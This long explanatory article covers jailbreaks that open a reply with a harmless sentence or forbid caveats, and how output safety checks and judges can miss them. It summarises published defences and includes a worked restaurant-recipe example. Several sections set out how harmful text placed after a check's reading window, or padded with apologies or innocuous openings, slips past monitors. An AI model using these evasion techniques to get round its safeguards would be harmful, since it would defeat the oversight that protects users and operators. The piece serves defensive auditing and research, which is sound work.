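# Jailbreaks that open with a harmless sentence, and how to test output safety checks against them

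## What a safety check on a response does

Most chatbots built on a large language model have things they should not write, such as instructions for weapons or a company's internal price list. One way developers enforce these limits is with an output check, an automatic test of the model's reply that determines whether the user may see it. The check can be as simple as a list of forbidden words or as complex as a second language model. It is a re-check if it follows an earlier check of the request or the model's own decision to answer.

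Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safeguards) make the model begin its reply with a harmless sentence and leave out its usual warnings. An output check may then pass text that it should block. Real cases involve material too harmful to print, so this example is a harmless one. Suppose a restaurant's website has an assistant that takes bookings and answers questions about allergens, but must not reveal the recipe for the house soup.

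### How a model writes a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It takes in a sequence of tokens and writes its reply one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one and adds it to the reply. If the request is x and the reply so far is r₁, …, rₜ₋₁, the model draws the next token from P(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁). It stops when it picks a token that marks the end.

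Every later token in a reply depends on the reply's opening (its first sentence or sentences, before the substance). *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) uses this to explain why some jailbreaks work. Training rewards a model for probable, coherent text, and once a reply has begun by agreeing, the most coherent continuation is to keep agreeing.

The opening of a response is a poor guide to what will follow. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), the developer's report on a model that checks replies, gives the example of half a sentence about making a compound, which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Similarly, "To make this soup, you would first need" could continue with "the chef's permission" instead of a recipe.

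Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a reply that declines is called a refusal. The model generates a refusal token by token, like any other reply, so refusing is a learned tendency, not a guarantee. A safe reply need not be a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model that answers properly and a model that declines because of the word "kill" both produce harmless replies. Replies therefore need separate labels for refusal and harm.

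A more dangerous mismatch occurs when a reply declines in its first clause and complies in its second. Lenin and colleagues sorted the 478,532 replies in their first training set by behaviour, and 7.0% partly refused and partly complied. They label such replies by content alone. If the restaurant's assistant apologises, says the recipe is confidential and then lists the ingredients with their weights, it has given away the recipe.

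Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 hazardous requests to eight openly available models, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but results varied widely between models. The share rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, while three of the larger ones produced fewer unsafe replies to the rewritten requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may refuse a prompt because it looks like a jailbreak, whatever the request inside it. They also leave open the possibility that the automatic scoring explains the result.

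### Three places to stop the recipe

A system has three chances to keep the recipe in the kitchen. It can screen the request before the model sees it, it can rely on the model to refuse, and it can screen the reply before the customer sees it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole arrangement as

Filter(LLM(Filter(P))),

where P is the prompt, the inner filter screens it, and the outer filter screens what the model made of it. On their definition a jailbreak has succeeded only if both filters let it through *and* the text that comes out serves the attacker's goal. That is stricter than the usual practice in jailbreak research, which tests the model on its own.

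Even with a good filter on requests, the outer filter is useful because a harmless request can lead to a harmful reply. A customer might ask the restaurant's assistant why the soup tastes so good, and the assistant might reveal too much. Lenin and colleagues describe conversations that escalate slowly, role-play that drifts, and a plain question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. The model may also be working from web pages or documents that the user didn't write, which can contain planted instructions.

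The model's own training does not close the gap either, though it has improved a great deal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model still did not refuse roughly one attack in twelve, though this rate does not apply to ordinary traffic because the tests consisted of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the model's refusals as one layer of protection, with further classifiers (models that sort text into categories) running behind it in the production system. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes this strategy as defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards so that the failure of any one does less damage.

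An outside check also leaves the model's weights unchanged, as *SoK* (2025), a survey of such guardrails, points out, so a business that rents a model can add one. The business will often have to write the rules itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) catalogues what vendors offer, including OpenAI's ready-made moderation service, which has categories such as harassment, hate, self-harm and violence. For anything else, OpenAI supplies a framework, and the application's builder defines what the check should block. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a custom check whose list of prohibited behaviour includes disclosing confidential information. This check is the last point of enforcement before the reply reaches the user, and it can block a reply even after an attack has influenced the model.

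Published results suggest that outside checks help a lot. Anthropic guards its Claude models with classifiers that watch both the request and the reply. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. These results are for both classifiers together, so they don't show how much the check on the reply contributed. Xin and colleagues tried ten published attack methods against a range of filters and found that nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. That is encouraging, but a restaurant will run only one filter, which may miss attacks that others would detect.

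### A model examines its own output

A language model can serve as the output check. In an early test in 2023, Phute and colleagues collected 50 harmful and 50 benign replies from each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They pasted each reply into a fixed question asking whether the text contained harmful content, then gave the question to a fresh instance of either model, which had to answer yes or no. The checking model needed no special training and could be the same model that had written the reply.

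When asked whether its own replies were harmful, GPT-3.5 was right 98% of the time and Llama 2 77% of the time. Both models caught 96% of their own harmful replies, so the gap came from the benign ones. Llama 2 flagged 42% of its benign replies, including one on how to open a spreadsheet. A single accuracy figure combines two errors with very different consequences for the operator, which are measured separately by the false negative rate (the share of unsafe replies that the check passes) and the false positive rate (the share of safe replies that it flags).

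Phute and colleagues also tested two orders, giving the examiner the question before the text in one version and after it in the other.

| Examiner | Replies written by | Accuracy, question first | Accuracy, question last | Benign replies flagged, question first | Benign replies flagged, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0% | 0% |
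| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 77.0% | 94.6% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 81.8% | 80% | 38% |

Most of Llama 2's false alarms about its own replies disappeared when the question came last, even though the replies and the model checking them were the same in both versions. A verdict can evidently depend on how the text is presented to the check as well as on what the text contains.

Phute and colleagues concluded that the method reduces the success rate of attacks to virtually zero. Establishing that would take more than 50 harmful replies per model, because two misses in 50 are compatible with a true miss rate above one in ten. For Llama 2, the researchers also selected explicitly harmful replies by hand, which makes the harm easier to detect. The study did not vary the opening of a reply while holding the rest fixed, so it does not show whether a harmless first sentence would have changed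 any verdict.

### Guard models and judges

Much of this work has since moved to guard models, which are trained specifically to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe. *Defensive M2S* (2026) calls guardrails based on language models the dominant approach to safety classification. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) separates a guard model's two tasks, which are judging whether a request is unsafe and judging whether a reply is unsafe *given the request*. Some guard models, called streaming guards, score a reply while it is still being written and can cut it off.

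A safety check needs to assess a response together with the request, because a response can look harmless on its own. Anthropic's testers got a model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, which left little for a classifier to flag if it processed only the response. When Anthropic replaced its separate classifiers with one that processes both the request and the response, successful attacks by human testers fell by more than half.

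WildGuard, the guard model that Rao and colleagues built, adds a third task, detecting whether the reply refuses. In their own test, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%. When they examined the replies that an early prototype mislabelled, most of the categories they found were replies that complied but included caveats or warnings. These errors are directly relevant to misleading openings because they came from the polite wording around the answer, although the prototype was classifying refusal rather than harm. Rao and colleagues wrote extra training examples of this kind to correct the problem.

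A judge is an automatic system that does similar work for researchers, who use it to label replies when they have thousands to score and cannot read them all. The same model may serve as a judge in an evaluation and as an output check in a product, but its errors have different effects. A faulty output check lets the recipe out or annoys a customer, while a faulty judge misleads its users about how good their safeguards are.

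Judges make mistakes fairly often. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges running on the same underlying model and found that their agreement with human labels varied substantially. Those that broke the question into parts did better than those that asked for one overall verdict. Maple and colleagues found that their own judges tended to label safe replies as unsafe, so their figures of 11.08% and 18.65% may both be too high.

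### A sentence about kitchen hygiene

In the restaurant example, a customer uses a jailbreak on the assistant. The first sentence of the assistant's reply is advice to wash your hands and keep the chopping board clean. The recipe starts in the second sentence, and the reply goes on to give all of it. The assistant would normally say that the house recipe is confidential, but here it doesn't.

The restaurant's output check covers only the first sentence of the reply. That sentence gives advice about clean hands, which breaks no rule, so the check classifies it correctly but passes the whole reply.

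Suppose the restaurant buys a better check that reads every reply to the end. The new check passes the same reply too, perhaps because a text that starts with hygiene resembles the ordinary kitchen advice the assistant gives. The missing remark about confidentiality doesn't show whether the reply is good or bad. Many good replies carry no warning, and OpenAI counts it as progress that GPT-6 Astra adds fewer excessive caveats.

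"Recheck evasion" would fairly describe both failures, but no paper appears to use it as an established name. The evidence comes from several lines of work, each with its own terms, chiefly on guard models, automatic judges and moderation of replies as the model writes them.

A check can pass a harmful reply because it never read the harmful part, or because it read that part and misjudged it. Both failures appear in the restaurant's log as a reply marked "safe". They need different repairs, because retraining won't help a check that never receives the second sentence, and showing more text won't help one that already reads the whole reply. Whoever fixes the check must therefore find out, for each harmful reply that passed, whether the check read the harmful part.

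## Finding out which part of the response a check reads

A check's window is the part of the response it reads. The guard model limits the window's length, but the surrounding code decides what text the model receives, which can be far less than that limit. An audit should therefore start with the running system and record the answers to six questions.

1. Does the check receive the reply alone, or the request and the reply?
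2. Which tokens of the reply does it read?
3. Does it run once, at intervals or at every token?
4. When does it stop running?
5. What happens to text beyond its length limit?
6. Is an unsafe verdict final, and what does the user still see after one?

Whether the check reads the request matters because a reply can look harmless without it. Some models also write out their reasoning before they reply. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes this reasoning as often informal, unstructured and long, and includes a separate test of the Qwen3Guard guard models on it. If customers can open the reasoning, the check needs to receive it too.

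Length limits are easy to overlook because they rarely matter in short tests. A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and that limit covers the check's instructions, the request and the reply together. If the limit is 2,000 tokens, the instructions take 300 and the customer pastes in a request of 1,500, only 200 tokens are left for the reply. If the reply is longer than that, the software may cut the excess from the end or the beginning, send it to the check in a second piece, or return an error. After an error, some applications block the reply and others show it.

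The last question matters when a check runs more than once. In HaloGuard 2.0, a guard model by Lenin and colleagues, an unsafe verdict is final, whatever the rest of the reply contains. A system that keeps only the latest verdict could flag the soup recipe at token 60 but clear the reply at token 200, after the text returns to kitchen hygiene.

Documentation can be out of date, so the restaurant should check it against the running system. The surest way is to log the exact text that reaches the guard model. If a vendor runs the check and returns only a score, the restaurant can submit the same long harmless reply several times to see how much the score varies, then change words at different positions. A score change clearly larger than that variation shows that the check read as far as the changed words. If earlier changes affect the score but many different changes after token 500 do not,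 the check probably stops reading near token 500.

### Checks that read only the opening

Some early defences read very little of a reply to save computation. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes RA-LLM, which relies on the model's own refusals instead of a harm detector. It recognises a refusal by comparing the start of the reply with a list of common refusal phrases, such as apologies. Jailbreak wording tends to be fragile, so deleting some of it often makes the model refuse again.

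1. The model answers the request. If the answer contains a phrase from the list, the system rejects the request.
2. Otherwise the system makes *n* copies of the request and deletes a random share *p* of the tokens from each.
3. The model starts a reply to each copy and stops after about ten tokens.
4. The system counts how many of these beginnings contain a refusal phrase. If their share is above a threshold *t*, it rejects the request. If not, the user gets the original answer.

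The default settings are n = 20, p = 0.3 and t = 0.2. The threshold is above zero because deletions can also spoil a harmless question. "Is there celery in the soup?" might lose the word "celery", and the model might apologise that it cannot answer. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the threshold. Its algorithm requires a share above 0.2, which means five refusals out of 20, but its worked example stops at four. An auditor would have to check the code to know which rule applies.

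Generating twenty full replies for every request would be slow. Cao and colleagues stop each reply after ten tokens, because refusals usually come at the start, and they end the trials early once the count settles the result. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, an ordinary reply took 20.97 seconds on average, and their defence added 3.93 seconds. The self-examination method of Phute and colleagues, which passes the whole reply back to a model, added 49.0 seconds in the same comparison.

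In its main test, RA-LLM cut the success rate of attacks that add automatically optimised text to the request from 98.7% to 10.7% on Vicuna-7B. The share of harmless questions that the model answered fell only from 99.3% to 98.7%. Another automated attack, AutoDAN, still succeeded 42.0% of the time.

A reply that begins with advice about washing your hands has no refusal phrase in its first ten tokens, so it counts as a pass whatever comes next. RA-LLM can still reject the request if enough of the shortened copies produce an immediate refusal. If those replies also began with hygiene advice, it would miss any refusal after the tenth token. This follows from the design, but Cao and colleagues did not test it. The defence held in their tests against attackers who knew about it, but those tests concentrated on the random deletions, for example by repeating the adversarial text so that some of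 it would survive.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, go further and use only the first token. Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection, ignores which word the model picks and looks at how confident the model was in picking it. They found that models tend to be less confident at the start of a reply to a jailbreak than at the start of a reply to an ordinary question. To widen the gap, they put a short encouraging instruction before the request and adjust the model's scores with a number called the temperature, τ. If *zᵥ* is the model's raw score for token *v*, the confidence is

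P = maxᵥ [exp(zᵥ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ/τ)],

and the system flags the request if P is below a chosen threshold.

The temperature can change which of two requests looks more suspicious. Suppose there are only three possible tokens. At τ = 1, raw scores of 10, 9 and 1 give a confidence of 0.73, while scores of 10, 8 and 8 give 0.79. At τ = 2 the order reverses, with 0.62 for the first set and 0.58 for the second. Raising the temperature lowers confidence more when the alternatives are evenly matched, a pattern that Chen, Xia and colleagues say is typical of jailbreaks.

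The method adds almost no running time, since the model computes these probabilities anyway. In a timing test, the model took 396 seconds with the method and 394 without it. But the method uses none of the reply's content, so two replies with the same first-token confidence get the same verdict even if only one contains the recipe. It works more like a screen on requests than a check on replies, and the restaurant shouldn't record it as reading any part of the reply.

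### Checks that run while the model writes

*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SENTINEL, a defence that reads both the request and the beginning of the reply. It relies on the observation that a reply tends to reflect what the user really wants, however elaborately the user disguises the request. SENTINEL compares stretches of 5, 10 and 15 tokens from the request and the reply, finds those closest in meaning and discards much of the rest. It then measures how closely the model's internal activity on the remaining text resembles the pattern associated with refusing. If the score is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless text, SENTINEL stops the reply and adds a refusal.

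SENTINEL runs every N tokens, for at most m checks. In the experiments, N and m were both 10, so the last check came at about token 100. The paper's default reply length is 1,024 tokens, so the checks cover roughly the first tenth of a reply that long. Chen, Wang and colleagues chose periodic checks because waiting for the complete reply would cause too much delay, and because harmful intent often shows after a few tokens.

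With these settings, no check reads a recipe that starts at token 300. SENTINEL might still stop the reply earlier because of something in the request, so the recipe won't necessarily reach the user.

The paper also reports a test of misleading openings. An attacker with full access to the model optimised text added to the request so that the model would begin in an agreeable tone, which was meant to keep the harmful intent from showing immediately. Across three attack methods on Vicuna-7B, between 3.00% and 6.67% of attempts succeeded, and many replies drifted off the subject or turned into gibberish. When the attacker also forced the harmful subject into the opening, the replies stayed on topic, but the success rates were similar, at 4.33% to 5.33%. SENTINEL therefore held up against an agreeable opening. Neither version of the attack tried to delay the harmful text until after the last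 check, so the results don't show what effect the 100-token limit has.

Jiang and Pan (2025), in *MetaDefense*, keep checking for as long as the model writes. They are concerned with customers who train a rented model further on their own data and include harmful examples. Their defence teaches the model to judge both the request and its own unfinished reply. Before the model answers, the system asks it whether the request is harmful or harmless and compares the probabilities of those two words. If "harmless" is more probable, the model writes a stretch of text, and the system then asks the same question about the partial reply. The length of each stretch is

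g = γ × P("harmless"),

where Jiang and Pan suggest γ = 32. The model continues only when "harmless" is the more probable answer, so if the two words take up nearly all the probability, each stretch is between about 16 and 32 tokens long. A harmless opening that makes the model more confident would lengthen the next stretch, but never beyond 32 tokens.

The printed algorithm doesn't check the final stretch of a reply. After each new stretch, the system first tests whether the reply has finished, and if it has, sends it to the user without another safety check. A reply that fits into the first stretch is therefore never checked, and thirty-two tokens is enough for a short list of ingredients. The released code may handle the end differently, and Jiang and Pan did not measure how often harmful text appears in the final stretch. When the algorithm does find harm, it returns the partial reply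 along with a safety reminder, so part of the recipe can reach the user even when the check works.

Jiang and Pan measured how much each check contributed. On Llama 2 7B, 78.8% of direct harmful requests succeeded when the model had no safety training. That fell to 25.1% with only the question about the partial reply, 1.4% with only the question about the request, and 1.0% with both. For requests disguised as role-play, the same three setups gave 32.8%, 7.5% and 7.2%. Most of the protection came from screening the request, so the low combined rate is weak evidence of how well the system would catch a recipe that appears in reply to an innocent question. The experiment does not show whether the unchecked ending contributed to the weaker result for partial replies.

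Streaming guards remove the gaps by scoring every token, but they score each token without the text that follows it. *FreoStream* (2026) links this limitation to needless blocking of sensitive but harmless replies and to weaker protection against jailbreaks. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that individual tokens carry too little meaning for stable verdicts and runs its check after each sentence instead.

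Even a guard that scores every token needs a rule for turning those scores into a decision. HaloGuard 2.0 marks a reply as unsafe if one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. Lenin and colleagues required the rule to catch harmful replies of one to three tokens, which rules that average over a long stretch can't do. Such short replies are rare in most test sets, so missing them hardly affects overall test results, but it would matter to a restaurant whose secret is a single ingredient.

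### Checks that wait for the whole reply

Most openly available guard models judge a reply only after it is complete, according to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) lists several well-known examples that do not support checking token by token, including WildGuard, ShieldGemma and two versions of Llama Guard. These models can read everything up to their length limit, including a recipe in the third paragraph.

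The application still has to hold back the reply until the check finishes. If it displays the text as the model writes it, the customer may read the recipe before the check flags it.

Some applications avoid the wait by giving these guard models unfinished replies. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) names ProtectAI and GuardrailsAI as examples of systems that treat the incomplete text at each step as a complete reply. You therefore can't tell what a check reads from the name of its guard model. Two restaurants could use the same model, one on whole replies and the other on the first 50 tokens, and get very different protection.

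The table shows what each design reads and what happens next. The settings come from the papers, and a real installation may use different ones.

| Design | What the check uses | How far it reads into the reply | When it runs | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Jailbreak Detection | Confidence in the first token | No content | Once | Flags the request as a jailbreak |
| RA-LLM | Refusal phrases in replies to the request and its shortened copies | About 10 tokens in each trial | Up to 20 trials per request | Rejects the request |
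| SENTINEL | Request and partial reply | About 100 tokens | Every 10 tokens, at most 10 times | Stops and adds a refusal |
| MetaDefense | Request, then request and partial reply | Up to the last check before the reply ends | At gaps of up to 32 tokens | Stops and returns the partial reply with a reminder |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Request and reply so far | Whole reply, unless stopped | At every token | The application decides |
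| Full-response guard | Usually request and reply | Whole reply, up to the length limit | Once, at the end | The application decides |

### The coverage condition

The onset of a harmful reply is the point where the text that makes it unsafe begins. Its position is the number of tokens before that point, so a reply that starts with the recipe has its onset at 0. Suppose a check reads the first *k* tokens and needs to see *j* tokens of the recipe before it can recognise it. If the recipe runs on without a break, the check can catch the reply only if

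onset + j ≤ k.

This is the coverage condition. Even when it is met, the check may misclassify what it reads and miss the reply.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 replies that reveal the recipe, 600 have their onset at token 0, 250 at token 30, 100 at token 80 and 50 at token 300. The restaurant's check reads the first 50 tokens and needs 10 tokens of recipe. It can catch the first two groups, because 0 + 10 and 30 + 10 are both below 50. It can't catch the other 150, because their recipe starts after the check stops reading, so even a perfect classifier has a false negative rate of 15% on these replies.

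The number of recipe tokens the check needs can matter as much as the size of the window. This table shows how many replies a perfect classifier would miss.

| Tokens read (k) | Missed if the check needs 10 recipe tokens | Missed if it needs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 400 |
| 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the window from 100 to 200 tokens makes no difference to a check that needs 10 recipe tokens, because every recipe the longer window catches starts early enough for the shorter one to catch too. The restaurant has to know where its recipes start before it can tell whether a longer window is worthwhile.

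A real classifier adds its own errors. If it misses 10% of the 850 replies within reach, that adds 85 misses, for a total of 235, or 23.5%. The restaurant could easily overlook the 150 late recipes, which make up the larger part of this figure. If its testers cut every reply to 50 tokens and label only what remains, those recipes are counted as kitchen tips that the classifier was right to pass, and the measured miss rate is 10%. Testers need to label the whole reply, even when the check reads only part of it.

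For a check that runs at intervals, *k* is the last position it reads on its final run. SENTINEL's default schedule gives a *k* of about 100. In *MetaDefense*, *k* depends on where the reply ends. If the checks run every 32 tokens and the reply ends at token 310, the last check is at token 288, so all nine checks miss a recipe that starts at token 300.

The interval between checks also affects how much of the recipe the model writes before it is stopped. Suppose the recipe starts after token 30 and the check needs 10 recipe tokens to detect it. If the check runs every 10 tokens, it can stop the reply at token 40. If it runs every 32 tokens, its first run covers only two recipe tokens, so it can't stop the reply until token 64, when the model has written 34 recipe tokens.

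The condition applies only to evidence in the reply. A check that also reads the request may block a recipe that appears late in the reply because the customer asked for it outright. RA-LLM and Free Jailbreak Detection don't look for harmful text, so starting it late doesn't by itself defeat them. Their success depends on whether the attack changes the signals they use.

### When people adapt to the check

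The 15% miss rate in the example depends on where the recipes started in replies to last month's customers, and that can change with the customers. If someone discovers that recipes in the second paragraph get through, later attempts may all aim for the second paragraph. If the recipe started at token 80 in all 1,000 replies, the same check would miss every one.

A low miss rate on ordinary traffic doesn't limit how high the miss rate can go once customers adapt. If all 1,000 recipes had started at token 0, a perfect classifier with a 50-token window would have caught them all, but its miss rate could still rise to 100% after customers adapted. Customers can learn about the window without access to the model's internals, just by noticing which replies arrive and which don't.

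Published test results can make short windows look safer than they are for the same reason. *From Judgment to Interference* reports that its streaming monitor performed comparably to full-reply detectors, at above 95%, after seeing the first 18% of a reply's tokens on average. That is useful evidence about replies like those in its dataset, but the restaurant can't use it to predict what happens when people deliberately delay the harmful part. In the first training set of Lenin and colleagues, only 2.2% of unsafe replies had any safe text before the harm, so using a short window would hardly change the score on a test with similar replies.

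Free Jailbreak Detection measures the effect of adaptation, though on the confidence signal and not the onset. Chen, Xia and colleagues report AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random jailbreak as more suspicious than a random harmless request, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On Vicuna-7B, the detector scored 0.796 against AutoDAN. When an attacker with full access to the model and the detector optimised an attack against both, the score fell to 0.476. Attacks developed on two other models and transferred to Vicuna were much less effective, and the detector scored 0.902 and 0.889 against them. The researchers suggest hiding the detection method from attackers, which may help against attacks that need full access to the detector.

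Adapting also has drawbacks for the attacker. In the SENTINEL test, forcing an agreeable opening often ruined the reply, and a model that has written 80 tokens about hygiene may keep writing about hygiene. The miss rate against attackers who adapt could therefore be well below 100%. To estimate it, the restaurant would have to place the recipe at positions it chooses, including some later than any in its log, and report the misses for each position.

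## Why an opening sentence or a missing caveat can change the verdict

If the restaurant lengthened its window to cover every reply in full, it would eliminate coverage failures but not judgement failures. In a judgement failure, the check processes the whole reply but gives the wrong verdict because of the text around the recipe.

For example, suppose a check adds up points and flags any reply that scores more than 5. The recipe scores 7, so the check flags it on its own. An opening about kitchen hygiene scores −3 because it resembles the assistant's ordinary advice. With that opening first, the total is 4 and the reply passes. If the window starts at the first token, lengthening it keeps the opening's −3 and only adds the points for later text. More of the recipe might push the total back above 5, while serving suggestions might lower it further.

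Real guard models base their verdict on all the text they receive, so the opening can affect the verdict even though they don't keep a tally like this.

### An apology in front of an unchanged reply

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (*Safer or Luckier?*, 2025) tested judges that read the whole reply. They added the same apology to the start of 4,606 replies to safety-related prompts, leaving the text otherwise unchanged. Eleven language models then compared each original with its apologetic copy and chose the safer one or called a tie. The right answer was always a tie, because the apology removed nothing harmful.

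Nine of the eleven judges favoured the apologetic copy. Its net win rate with those judges (how often it won minus how often it lost) ranged from 39% to 97%, and was highest with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Cohere's Command R Plus was almost unaffected, at −2%. The smaller Command R favoured the other copy, at −49%.

The effect shrank when the replies differed in content. In a second test, the judges compared replies from two models, and the researchers added the apology to all the replies from one of them. The apology raised that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points.

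Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's explanation is that models usually apologise when they refuse, so apologies and safe replies tend to occur together. A judge can then agree with human labels much of the time by responding to the apology. They found that judges that agreed more closely with humans were not necessarily more resistant to added text, so a good accuracy score doesn't rule out this problem.

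These were comparisons, but an output check has to pass or block a single reply. A judge that prefers the apologetic copy of a harmful reply might still label both unsafe. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tests single verdicts and reports that adding one sentence can flip specific judges' verdicts at rates far above their noise floor.

### Why jailbreaks rule out caveats

Many jailbreaks tell the model to leave out apologies, warnings and disclaimers, even though an apology in the reply would help the attacker if it makes most judges more lenient. They do this because of the effect on the model, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) explain in *Jailbroken* by competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict.

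A customer in the restaurant might ask for the soup recipe and add that the reply must not apologise or mention confidentiality.

1. The rule looks like a harmless request about style, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow it.
2. Following the rule makes the usual first words of a refusal less probable, so the model is more likely to begin with an answer.
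3. Once the reply has begun as an answer, the model tends to keep answering.

Other jailbreaks ask for a particular innocuous opening. The model follows that instruction too, and the opening makes a refusal an unlikely continuation.

Wei and colleagues tried both techniques on 32 harmful requests and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 complied with one request when they sent the requests unchanged. It complied with eight when they added rules against apologies and caveats, and with none when they reversed the rules to encourage apologies. It complied with seven when they asked for a specific opening, and with two when they replaced that opening with a plain greeting. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 complied with five requests when given the rules against apologies and caveats, but with none when asked for the specific opening.

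The reversed rules are the most informative part of the experiment because they have much the same form as the originals. The difference between eight and none therefore suggests that the ban on caveats itself mattered. With only 32 requests, though, the difference between eight and seven is too small to mean anything. Because the models were proprietary, Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly. They expected that larger models alone would not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in what developers train the model to do.

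### Safety training and the first few tokens

A year later, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examined why the opening influences the model so much. Given 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They then forced the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, to begin its replies with a refusal phrase. Its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, the share fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. These models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training could therefore produce most of the safe behaviour by changing only the first few tokens.

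To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the base and chat versions at each position in a set of harmful replies. They used the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

D = Σᵥ P_chat(v) log [P_chat(v) / P_base(v)],

where the sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. D is zero when both versions give the same probabilities. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer and let the chat models continue, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part grew longer.

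Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. They suggest it happens partly because people who write training examples rarely start to answer a harmful request and then refuse. The restaurant's assistant may have been trained on thousands of polite refusals but no reply that lists two ingredients and then refuses to give the rest.

Some of the drop from 68.6% may come from GPT-4, which judged which replies were harmful. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that later versions of GPT-4 strongly favour replies that open with an apology. The comparison of probabilities doesn't use a judge, so it doesn't have this weakness.

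Later work mostly supports the finding and offers reasons for it. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from a model's tendency to continue a reply the way it began. Training on an example refusal raises each token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The increase for a first token with p = 0.05 is therefore 95 times the increase for a later token with p = 0.99. The start of the refusal makes the rest easy to predict, so the model learns little from the later tokens.

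Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If the base model gives every token after some point a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its next-token probabilities (how strongly they respond to a change in the model's weights) is smaller than C√(2ε) at those positions. C is a fixed limit on how strongly the model's raw scores respond to such a change. The theorem is useful when ε is tiny, but the researchers describe probabilities of around 0.5 as already high in real refusals and harmful replies, because the same thing can be worded in many ways. At ε = 0.5 the limit on the gradient is just C, which gives no reason to expect a small gradient. So they present their measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption.

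*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive a stronger training signal under all the common training methods.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that the evidence fits shallow alignment in selected models and settings, but warns that it doesn't show that training affects only style. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity carries a clear safety signal throughout a reply, and that this signal gets stronger as the reply grows. Researchers can read the signal by inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A model's internal activity may therefore indicate that a reply is harmful even as the model continues writing it.

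Developers can also train for more depth. Qi and colleagues found that training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals often made models more robust. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that write out their reasoning. These models tend to follow a misleading start, and training on such starts teaches them to override it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before it commits to an answer. The changes from safety training are then spread over the assessment and peak near the decision.

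*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still calls deep alignment an open challenge. Lyu and colleagues argue that extending refusals by a few more tokens isn't enough, and that a model must also be able to recover from harmful text wherever it appears in a reply.

### The effect on the model and the effect on the check

Shallow training concerns a model that is still writing. A hygiene tip at the start of a reply can make the recipe more likely to follow. For a check that receives the finished reply, the recipe is either there or not, and the tip can affect only how the check classifies it. The probability that a customer gets the recipe is

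P(leak) = P(model writes the recipe) × P(check passes it, given that the model wrote it).

Suppose the model writes the recipe in reply to 2% of requests for it, and the check misses 5% of those replies. The leak rate is then 0.1%. If a jailbreak raises the 2% to 20%, the leak rate rises tenfold to 1%, even though the check works as well as before. If the opening also raises the miss rate to 25%, the leak rate is 5%.

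A rise in leaks therefore doesn't show that the opening caused the check to fail. The restaurant has to label the replies by content and calculate the two figures separately. Even a higher miss rate on jailbreak traffic wouldn't prove that the opening was responsible, because jailbroken replies may also differ from others in length, format or wording. To test that, the restaurant needs to compare the check's verdicts on the same recipe with and without the opening.

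### Caveats can push the verdict either way

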